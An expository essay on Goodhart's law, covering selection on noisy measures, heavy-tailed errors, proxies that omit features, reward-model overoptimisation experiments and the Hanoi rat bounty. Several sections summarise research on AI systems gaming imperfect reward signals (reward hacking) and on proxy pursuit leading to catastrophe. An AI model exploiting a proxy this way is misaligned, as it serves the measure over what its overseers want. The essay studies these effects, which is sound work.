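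## Selecting on a noisy measure

Suppose the housing association has settled what it means by honesty, so that each applicant has a true level of it. Suppose also that the written test measures that level with some error and that nobody has bought the coaching book. The committee should still expect its top scorer to be less honest than her score suggests.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart, one of four kinds they distinguish. Selecting for a high measure also selects for the error in it. In the *extremal* kind, selection reaches values so unusual that the relationship between the measure and the goal seen at ordinary values no longer holds. In the *causal* kind, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that changes that relationship. In the *adversarial* kind, other people with different goals break the relationship by causing one of the other three effects.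 The kinds often occur together.

### Why winners are overrated

The simplest model of the regressional kind is M = G + noise, where M is the score, G is honesty, and the noise is anything else that moved the score, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. We can scale honesty so that applicants average 0 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Suppose the noise has the same average and standard deviation, and that both are normally distributed (bell-shaped) and independent of each other. Each then has a variance, the square of the standard deviation, of 1. Because they are independent, their variances add, so the score has a variance of 2. The correlation between score and honesty is 1/√2, or 0.71.

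Suppose an applicant scores 2. She might have an honesty of 2 and noise of 0, or an honesty of 0 and noise of 2. Since honesty and noise have the same distribution, we should expect each to contribute half of the score, so her expected honesty is 1. In general, the share of a score that we should credit to the goal is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)), which here is one half.

If the committee shortlists the top tenth of a large pool, their scores average 2.48 and their honesty averages half of that, 1.24 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect measure, the shortlist's honesty would average 1.755, and with random selection it would average 0. The test therefore makes the shortlist look twice as far above the mean as it is, but using it still achieves 71 per cent of the improvement that a perfect test would.

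*Why the tails come apart* (2015), an essay on this pattern, uses baseball pitches as an example. A ball's speed leaving the pitcher's hand correlates strongly with its speed over the plate, but the balls that leave the hand fastest are not the very fastest over the plate. On a graph of two correlated quantities, the points fill a rough, tilted ellipse, and the rightmost point is usually not the highest. For the same reason, the top scorer in a large pool is rarely the most honest applicant.

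Within the top tenth, the correlation between score and honesty is only 0.38. This counts as a Goodhart effect if we go by the correlation, but the test is exactly as accurate as it was. The correlation is lower because it depends on how much the people being compared differ, and people in the top tenth have similar scores. The rule for reading a score hasn't changed, since at every level honesty still accounts, on average, for half of a score's distance from the mean. Whether Goodhart's own sentence covers this case is debatable, because no regularity has collapsed. A committee that checked the test only on people it had shortlisted might find the correlation of 0.38 and mistakenly blame coaching.

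Decision analysts have the same problem when they choose between projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect to be disappointed. In their example, reproduced in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the analyst's estimate of each has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then often has the highest estimate even without a lucky error. The original figures for this smaller effect came from a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, and the pattern remained.

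Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, checked this kind of arithmetic on real data. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. A program scores each new version on a small set of tasks and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang scored every version on 600 further tasks. They then repeatedly split those tasks into two parts, picked the best version in each batch on one part and rescored it on the other. When they used 16 tasks to pick the winner, its lead over the batch average on the other part was only 1 to 51 per cent of its lead on those 16, depending on the setting. A formula that assumes normal distributions predicted this percentage with an average error of 6.4 percentage points. The error fell to 3.4 points when they used the actual distribution of the versions' effects, which included occasional very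 bad results.

### "Just use Bayes"

A common reply is that anyone who knows about the problem can correct for it. The committee starts with what it believes about applicants in general, here that their honesty averages 0 with a variance of 1, and uses Bayes' rule to combine this belief with the score. A score of 2 becomes an estimate of 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and people who do it with the right starting beliefs will not be disappointed on average. Smith and Winkler proposed a version of it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, says that its author published a paper with much the same analysis a year after theirs.

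But halving every score leaves the applicants in the same order, so the committee shortlists the same people. Their honesty still averages 1.24, and the only gain is that the committee now expects 1.24 instead of 2.48. No calculation on the same scores will close the gap to 1.755, because the scores don't contain enough information about honesty. An applicant who scores 2 still has about an 8 per cent chance of being less honest than the average applicant. To do better, the committee needs more information. Averaging four such tests with independent errors, for example, would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the average honesty of the top tenth to 1.57.

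Shrinkage can improve the choice itself when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose Ann scores 2.4 on one test, while Ben averages 2.0 over four. Ann's estimate shrinks by half, to 1.2, but Ben's shrinks by only a fifth, to 1.6, so the committee should prefer Ben even though Ann's raw score is higher.

The method also needs starting beliefs from somewhere. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian results are sensitive to these beliefs, arguably more so after winners have been selected. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate a winner's effect accurately or to choose well.

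Hu and Tang's results show that the two aims can be very different. They gave some of their systems a Bayesian rule for accepting changes, calibrated on earlier runs, but this rule did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. Their systems reused the same tasks at every step, so this is weak evidence about decisions that each rest on fresh data. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 tasks that had not been used for selection removed the average bias from the estimates, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

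Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided". In a later post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim calls regressional and extremal effects over-optimisation mistakes that should be avoidable. Both statements can be right, because with an imperfect test the committee will miss some of the most honest applicants, but it doesn't have to believe the winners' scores.

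### One clerical error in a thousand

So far, large errors have been extremely rare, because normal distributions thin out very quickly. Suppose instead that 100,000 people apply and that clerical mistakes add 10 points to the scores of a random 1 in 1,000 of them. Everything else stays the same. The table gives the average honesty of the people selected.

| Applicants selected | Without clerical errors | With clerical errors |
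|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Top 1,000 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Top 200 | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| Top 100 | 2.38 | about 0 |

Clerical errors barely affect the top tenth, because they put only 100 of those 10,000 people there. But almost all of the top 100 are there because of a clerical error, so they are about as honest as 100 people picked at random. A committee that kept getting stricter would therefore do better at first and then much worse.

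This problem would not be apparent from the usual validity figure, because the slips reduce the correlation between score and honesty over the whole pool only from 0.71 to 0.69. Two tests with nearly the same correlation can therefore be about equally good for making a longlist, even though one is useless for picking the top 100.

Bayes' rule helps a good deal here if the committee knows about the slips. An applicant who scores 5 almost certainly had no slip, and her expected honesty is about 2.5. An applicant who scores 7 has probably had ten points added to a score of −3, so her expected honesty is about −1.3. The committee should choose the applicant who scored 5. If it didn't know about the slips, it would halve both scores and choose the one who scored 7.

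Capping the test's scores at 4 would also help. About 330 people would tie at the top, and only 100 of them would be there by mistake. Picking from them at random would give an average honesty of about 1.5.

The example is artificial in that every slip adds the same bonus. If the committee took only the top scorer, her expected honesty would be about 1.8, because she would be the best of 100 people who had all received that bonus, and among them the score is informative again. If slips varied in size and a few were enormous, the top scorer's expected honesty might not recover in this way.

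### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When a score is the sum of honesty and noise, and both are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from fairly high values of both. If the noise is heavy-tailed and honesty is not, a very high score usually comes from extreme noise and an ordinary level of honesty.

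El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out the consequences of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Their model is again M = G + error, with the error independent of the goal in all but one of their results. They keep only the top fraction of cases by M, progressively shrink that fraction, and ask what happens to the correlation between M and G among the remaining cases. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

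When goal and error are both normal, the correlation does go to zero, but extremely slowly, and the average goal keeps rising. When the goal has a fixed maximum and the errors are exponential, with tails on the border between light and heavy, the average goal rises and then stays flat. With the same kind of goal but power-law errors, where doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed factor, the average goal rises and then falls back to its level without selection. If goal and error both follow power laws, the correlation among the top cases becomes negative when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, and approaches 1 when the goal's tail is heavier. In the second case, the measure gets better the harder people select on it, which is an exception to Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that an inexact measure necessarily diverges from the goal in the tail.

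Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general result about the average goal value of everyone above a threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, that average returns to the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average above the threshold grows without bound.

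El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent can backfire, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is too strict as general advice. With the housing association's correlation of 0.71, the rule would allow no selection at all, yet with normal errors the average honesty of those selected keeps rising, from 1.24 in the top tenth to 1.88 in the top hundredth. Even in one of their own cases with power-law errors, the correlation turned negative only when about one in four million were selected, whereas the rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

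Errors that are independent of honesty also can't make a shortlist worse than a random draw, whatever their distribution. An applicant's chance of passing any given threshold either rises with her honesty or stays the same, so those who pass are at least as honest on average as the whole pool. Heavy-tailed errors can waste the effort of testing and undo the gains of milder selection, but the association would end up with less honest people on average than it would get by drawing lots only if the errors favoured the less honest.

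### Errors that favour the wrong people

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They also sort the outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal as selection gets stricter:

- With *no* Goodhart effect, the measure stays informative and the average goal climbs to its maximum.
- In the *benign* form, the correlation among the top cases fades to zero, but the average goal still climbs to its maximum.
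- In the *weak* form, the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the *strong* form, it sinks to its minimum.

"Strong" has a different meaning here than in the 2024 paper. A measure with independent power-law errors eventually does no better than a lottery. It was strong under the 2024 definition but is weak under the new one. The housing association's test, with its normal errors and no clerical slips, is benign.

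Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when goal and error are both normally distributed, letting them depend on each other does not change the outcome. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that score and honesty are positively correlated in the whole pool. Stricter selection then always raises average honesty, even if less honest applicants tend to get luckier scores, though that tendency does make the test less valid.

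Their second case combines dependence with heavy tails. Honesty runs from 0 upwards, and errors always favour the applicant and tend to be larger the less honest she is. As the threshold rises, the average honesty of those who pass sinks towards 0. This is proxy failure, and the committee would choose more honest applicants on average by drawing lots. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had built a still worse example, in which the average value of the goal falls without limit even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal. Both examples are constructed and prove only that such outcomes are possible. But people who set out to fool a test of honesty could well produce errors of this kind, since the least honest have the most to hide.

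A high correlation does not prevent this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated programs that recommend content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. Their measure of his satisfaction underestimated the drift, but across 100,000 candidate programs it had a correlation of 0.8 with his true satisfaction. The best program had a true value of 56,539, while the program that scored highest on the measure had a true value of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say their model is too simple to be compelling evidence about real systems.

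There is little evidence on how often real errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues looked at reward models, programs that learn to predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. Developers then use these predictions as a target in training. The scores from two publicly available reward models mostly looked close to normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed as well. Kwa and colleagues add that their theorems about selection require the errors to be independent of the answers' true quality, and that they probably are not.

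The housing association could make a similar check without knowing how honest anyone really was. With 100,000 applicants and normal errors, the highest score should be a little above 6, so a hundred scores clustered around 10 would stand out. Errors that moderately favour the less honest would not produce such a cluster, and the committee could detect them only by comparing scores with how people had behaved.

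## Pushing a measure beyond the range where it was checked

A very high score can mislead even if the test has no random error. Suppose the housing association checked its test on volunteers who all scored between 30 and 70, and found that honesty rose steadily with the score. If it then appoints an applicant who scored 98, it is assuming that the pattern continues into a range where it has no evidence.

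This is the extremal kind of Goodhart effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two forms. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but people use a simpler one that is only roughly right in the range they observed. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − 0.01M³. When M is 1, G is 0.99, and when M is 2, G is 1.92, so anyone who has seen only values up to 2 will probably conclude that G = M. But when M is 10, G is 0. Someone who picks the options with the highest M will select values where the missing term matters most.

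In a *change of regime*, the relationship people observed is right for the range they checked, but a different one holds beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than its makers allowed for. An insurer could use its readings to predict storm damage correctly in every ordinary gale, but at the top of the instrument's range, the same reading would go with more damage than the insurer expected. Sometimes the wind itself changes regime, as when wind speed depends on height differently within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, than above it.

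Studying the original range more carefully can sometimes reveal a missing term, but not a change of regime outside that range. Neither definition explains why a relationship would fail at the extremes, or why the failure would leave anyone worse off.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, offer an explanation for one common type of proxy, which counts some of the things people care about and omits the rest. They had in mind a person who gives a machine an objective, but their model also fits a school that cares about education and pursues test scores. It has four parts:

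- The state of the world is a list of *features*, each of them a number. True utility, which is how good the state is overall, goes up whenever any feature goes up.
- Resources are limited and every feature uses some, so beyond a certain point one feature can rise only if another falls. Each feature also has a minimum.
- The proxy ignores at least one feature and rises with each of the others.
- The machine changes the state little by little until the proxy is as high as it can go.

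Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there.

Suppose the association's treasurer divides 40 hours a week between chasing unpaid rent and keeping the accounts in order. The association cares about both but judges her only by the rent she collects, and she honestly tries to collect as much as she can. As long as she spends any time on the accounts, she could collect a little more rent by using that time to chase tenants, so she reaches the maximum only when she spends no time on the accounts. The general proof uses the same reasoning, since the machine can always lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts.

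This depends on the assumption that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for the others. But a treasurer who abandoned the accounts would soon lose track of which tenants owed rent and collect less of it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has each feature at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two features can't go below 0. Fully optimising the proxy then takes revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and the others to 0, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell.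 It ended below its starting level whichever two features the proxy included.

Maximizing a proxy can push a feature it omits to its minimum and still produce the best outcome. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two features, x and y, neither of which can go below 0 and which can add up to at most 5. True utility is x + 2y, so the best state has x at 0 and y at 5. Maximizing a proxy that counts only y produces this same state.

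Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need a further condition, which Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of states that the available resources allow and that reach a chosen level of utility, ignoring the features' minimums. Compactness requires this set to be closed and bounded for every such level, so that going far enough in any direction either uses up the resources or brings utility below the chosen level. Roughly, it holds when each feature brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. Given Compactness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of utility, full optimisation will end below it if the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough.

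### When the proxy does harm

Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong, and he tests it on a small example. The features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can go below 0, and true utility is x + y. Resources are limited so that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, which means each extra unit of a feature uses twice as many resources as the one before. True utility is highest when both features are about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64.

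Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. The proxy is highest when beauty is 0 and happiness is about 4.25. The table shows the path of a machine that starts with both features at 3 and always takes the quickest route to more happiness.

| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
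| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first there are resources to spare, so happiness rises without any loss of beauty. After that, the machine has to give up beauty to increase happiness, and each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. The last unit adds only 0.08 units of happiness. The machine ends at a value 1.75 lower than where it started. If it had started at (2, 2), which has a value of 4, it would have ended in the same state with a gain of 0.25.

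Compactness holds from both starting points, so it can't explain why the proxy does harm from one and not the other. Neth calls it too weak for this reason. Compactness guarantees a loss only if beauty's minimum is low enough, and a minimum of 0 isn't low enough when starting from (2, 2).

He calls Compactness too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, we could convert x + y into a number between 0 and 1 that still ranks every state in the same order. The proxy would lead to the same state as before, which would still be worse than (3, 3), but Compactness would no longer hold.

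Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every possible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Fully optimising the proxy reduces every feature it omits to its minimum. This misses the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and leaves things worse than they were at the start if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point, because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance fails from (2, 2) but holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

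The new conditions also require less precision about value. Actual Balance only requires us to rank states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance only requires us to know which are best.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. Once we know that the omitted features will end at their minimum, the condition adds little beyond the claim that this outcome would be worse than the present. It is still useful, because people can often judge whether it is true. The association's members may be unable to put a number on well-kept accounts, but they can be fairly sure that they prefer their present treasurer to one who collects every penny of rent and keeps no accounts. Neth's general argument for the condition is that the present state of the world is usually somewhat well-rounded.

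He also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best possible state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest, which here is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when starting from (2, 2).

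Ideal proxy loss is the most value that anyone should give up to pursue the true goal instead of the proxy. Suppose measuring beauty and taking it into account uses up 2 units. That leaves 4.64, which is more than the 4.25 from the proxy. Pursuing the true goal is the best choice from (2, 2), but (3, 3) is already worth 6, so from there it would be better to change nothing.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems. It points out that much of the theory compares a system with the best possible one, and that a system can fall short of the best and still do good. Its threshold for harm is what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. This differs from Neth's threshold when the world is changing anyway. If happiness and beauty were both going to decline, a system that slowed the decline would do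 some good, even though the world would be worse than when the system started.

### How soon the harm begins

All these theorems are about where the process ends, not how long it takes or whether true utility rises for years beforehand or falls on the first day. In the table, true utility stays at or above its starting level until beauty drops below 2. A machine that removed all the beauty first and then increased happiness would reach the same final state, but true utility would fall from 6 to 3 at once. Because the theorems cover both machines, we would need to assume something about the route to say anything about timing, as Neth acknowledges. A project might also run out of money, or its managers might lose interest, well before the harm begins.

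Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest some ways to keep true utility rising. One is to stop the machine from changing the omitted features, so that any rise in the proxy is also a rise in true utility. Starting from (3, 3), the machine would then halt at (3.58, 3), with a true utility of 6.58. Another is to keep changing the proxy. At (3.58, 3), the same resources produce one and a half times as much beauty as happiness, so the person in charge should now tell the machine to pursue beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a combination of the two methods leads to the best possible state.

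Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and know how much each one matters at the moment. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. His more modest suggestion is to stop when things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. People can often notice a decline without measuring every feature, although the damage may take time to show and may have a cause other than the proxy.

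### Experiments with reward models

To find out when the harm begins in a particular case, someone has to push the proxy while tracking the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with reward models, which predict people's ratings of an AI system's answers. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, called gold scores, as the goal. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these judgements to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

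They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the language model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores. To measure how far either method had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the mix of answers differs from what the language model produced at the start. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-n closely followed the formula

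R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is largest when d = α/2β, and by twice that distance all of it is gone. With reinforcement learning the gold score also rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data both improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. As a precaution, developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty only made the model stop sooner on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

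They think that extremal effects were the main cause of the fall. A language model optimized hard against a proxy produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may have learned to reward length without limit. This explanation is plausible, and they had seen overlong answers in other experiments, but the shape of the curve doesn't prove it. Errors independent of quality could also have caused a fall if they were heavy-tailed, though not if they were normally distributed.

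The gold scores also came from a program. Any further gap between that program's judgements and what people want is missing from the results.

### Stopping in time

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used simulated worlds small enough to calculate the true reward exactly. These included grids that a machine had to cross, some with a cliff beside the route, as well as branching trees and random networks of states. The researchers drew true rewards at random and paired each with proxies that resembled it to varying degrees. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases as they pushed harder on the proxy. This shows that pushing hard on an imperfect proxy often does no harm, but the percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real measures fail.

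They explain the fall with geometry. The machine's possible behaviours can be pictured as points in a solid with flat faces, and the goal and the proxy as two directions. If the angle between the directions is less than 90 degrees, a machine that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also makes progress towards the goal. When it reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and moving in the direction that still raises the proxy may take it away from the goal.

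From this they derive a rule that the machine should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below the sine of the largest angle that the designer thinks possible. (This assumes that the proxy gains 1 per unit when the machine moves straight in the proxy's direction.) The rule also works in Neth's example, where the boundary is a curve. The goal there gives equal weight to happiness and beauty, so it lies at 45 degrees to a proxy that counts only happiness, and the threshold is 0.71. Starting from (3, 3), the machine gains 1 unit of happiness per unit of distance until it reaches (3.58, 3). Beyond that point it would gain only 0.55, so it stops, with a true utility of 6.58. From (2, 2), where true utility is 4, it stops at (4, 2), where true utility is 6. Full optimisation from (2, 2) would have ended at 4.25, which is still an improvement but loses most of the gain available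 from the proxy.

The designer has to know how wrong the proxy might be. If she believed the angle was at most 5 degrees, the machine would not stop until about (4.20, 0.69), which is worth 4.89.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in settings where they knew the angle. It prevented every fall but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops optimisation as soon as the score on any goal within the permitted angle would begin to fall, even if the score on the actual goal would have kept rising. They recommend it mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

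### How much pressure the data will bear

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they could not find a simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If people supply M comparisons between answers and the language model may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

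√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds log M, more pressure can't bring any further gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. A developer should therefore let the divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the data, which is very slow. By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons 500 times, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the limit by only about 40 per cent.

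Aouad and colleagues used the same experimental design as Gao and colleagues, but with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the judgements, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks when the judgements were consistent, and about 95 per cent when they contained random errors. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, so the formula's exact form is less certain than the slow growth of the peaks.

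The formula gives the point where more pressure stops helping, which may not be where it starts to do harm. In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, a proxy that makes the best use of the data levels off at the limit and never falls. They have not yet tested the formula on human judgements.

Newer training methods have not removed the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation also occurs when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows it, but each round brings a smaller improvement.

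A proxy can also go badly wrong without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a machine can pass through a useful intermediate state on its way to a goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a very long wait. The proxy is correct except that it also gives one-twentieth of that reward for being in the intermediate state. A machine that maximises its average proxy reward will stay in the intermediate state and never go on to the goal.

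In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable machine that pursues any fixed proxy based only on outcomes will bring about a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They assume, among other things, that nearly all the outcomes such a machine could bring about are worth far less than the world as it is, which makes the result much less surprising. They accept that most known cases of machines exploiting a faulty objective have been harmless. Random or simple behaviour is also safe in their model, because reaching the disastrous outcomes takes great competence. And if the designers limit the machine's capabilities by the right amount, they avoid the catastrophe and still get valuable results from the same imperfect proxy.

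## Acting on a measure, and people who game it

A school that admits the pupils with the highest test scores doesn't change those pupils. If it tries to raise its pupils' scores, it has to change something, and the change can break the link between scores and learning even when every score stays within the usual range. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal kind of Goodhart effect. In their example, a planner uses a model of local wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Windmills slow the wind, so if she builds enough of them in one area, the model stops working there, even if it was accurate before.

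### Three places to intervene

The school might act on a *shared cause* of the measure and the goal. Suppose it wants good results in the final examination and uses a mock examination to find out which pupils need help. Exam technique, such as watching the time, affects both results. If each result is the sum of technique and an unrelated part specific to that paper, and all three vary equally, the correlation between the two results is 0.5. Teachers then drill the weaker pupils in technique until pupils differ only half as much in it as before. The correlation drops to 0.2, or to 0 if all pupils end up with the same technique. Pupils now do better in the final examination because of the drilling, but the mock has become a poor guide to who needs help.

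The school might instead act on an *intermediate step* between the goal and the measure. A pupil who understands the French Revolution can write a good essay about it, which earns a high mark. If the school gives every pupil a model essay to memorise, the essays no longer depend on understanding. Marks go up, and any remaining differences come from the pupils' memory or from the marker. The pupils may understand the Revolution as well as before, but nobody can tell from the marks.

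A teacher can also act on the measure itself by changing the marks after the test. If she changes only some of them, the marks become less useful but still have some value.

Drilling exam technique raises ability, which is the goal, as well as marks, which are the measure, so it isn't gaming. Handing out the model essay or altering the marks raises only the measure. Someone who knows only that marks have risen and become a poorer guide to ability can't tell which of these happened without finding out what the school did.

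### People who know what the measure is

In these cases the school both uses the measure and makes the change. If the teacher alters marks because the school judges her by them, Manheim and Garrabrant call the case adversarial, because she has goals of her own.

A person can exploit a measure even if nobody rewards her for a high score. Suppose a school buys textbooks according to how well trial classes do on a test. A book's result is the sum of how much it teaches and how closely its exercises match the test. The publisher cares only about profit per copy, so its sales director offers the school only books that are above average on both profit and match, or below average on both. Profits across this catalogue are average, so it looks harmless. But the school's method favours books that match the test, and in this catalogue those are the profitable ones. If teaching, match and profit are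 independent across all the publisher's books and normally distributed with the same spread, 95 per cent of the catalogue's top tenth by test result will be above average on both match and profit.

The sales director has made the school select for profit without changing any book or score. This is a mild version of a model that Manheim and Garrabrant associate with Campbell's law. The school loses nothing here, because the books it buys teach as well as the ones it would otherwise have bought. If the sales director filtered more strictly, offering only books with extreme combinations of profit and match, differences in match would outweigh differences in teaching, and the school would choose worse books.

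More often, the person using the measure creates the motive by rewarding high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call the results cobra effects and distinguish two forms. Suppose the school pays teachers a bonus based on their classes' average scores. One teacher gives her class the test questions in advance. Nobody had done this before the bonus, so nobody could have learned from the old scores how much a leak would affect new ones. Another teacher tries twenty sets of exercises and keeps the set that produced the highest scores. This isn't dishonest, but that set probably did best partly by luck, so the bonus has only made the regressional effect worse.

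### Rats in Hanoi

In 1995 the historian Michael Vann found a file named "Destruction of Animals in the City" in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. It held about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902. The daily count started at a few hundred, soon reached 7,000 to 14,000 on many days, once passed 20,000, and then dwindled to nothing. Vann found no explanation in the file and spent about two decades piecing the story together. He tells it in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini about Vann's book of the same name.

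The French had built sewers under their part of the city in the 1890s. Brown rats, which had come from China on ships and trains, settled in the sewers and sometimes climbed out of the toilets. Plague was spreading from southern China, and researchers had recently discovered that rat fleas carried it. When Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, the city offered the public a few cents for each rat's tail brought to a police station. After three months, officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing the animals to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

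*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the officials had first paid for whole corpses and switched to tails when the heaps became a nuisance. The switch made fraud easier because a tail, unlike a corpse, doesn't prove that a rat has died. Neither proves that the rat came from a Hanoi sewer.

John and colleagues add that the rat population surged at the end, when people released animals that had become worthless. If so, this was proxy failure, and the city would have had fewer rats without the bounty. But they also point out that a continuous rat census would not have been feasible, so a surge in live rats is much harder to establish than the fraud. The daily forms can't settle the matter because they only record what people handed in.

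### The cobras of Delhi

Vann told Freakonomics that he was pushing to replace the name "the cobra effect" with "the rat effect", and the evidence supports him. In the usual story, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras, residents bred cobras to collect the money, and the officials cancelled the bounty. The breeders then released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call these events "supposed". The columnist in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) accepts the rat story but had seen nothing to suggest that the cobra events ever happened.

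*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, a snake-rescue organisation in India, draws on newspapers and government records from the period. It traces the name "cobra effect" to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert, and the rumours of snake breeding to Madras, Bombay and Bengal rather than Delhi. The Madras government paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and for 425,057 in March 1873. Two months later it halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A London newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding snakes, but doubted it because the supply of wild ones seemed unlimited.

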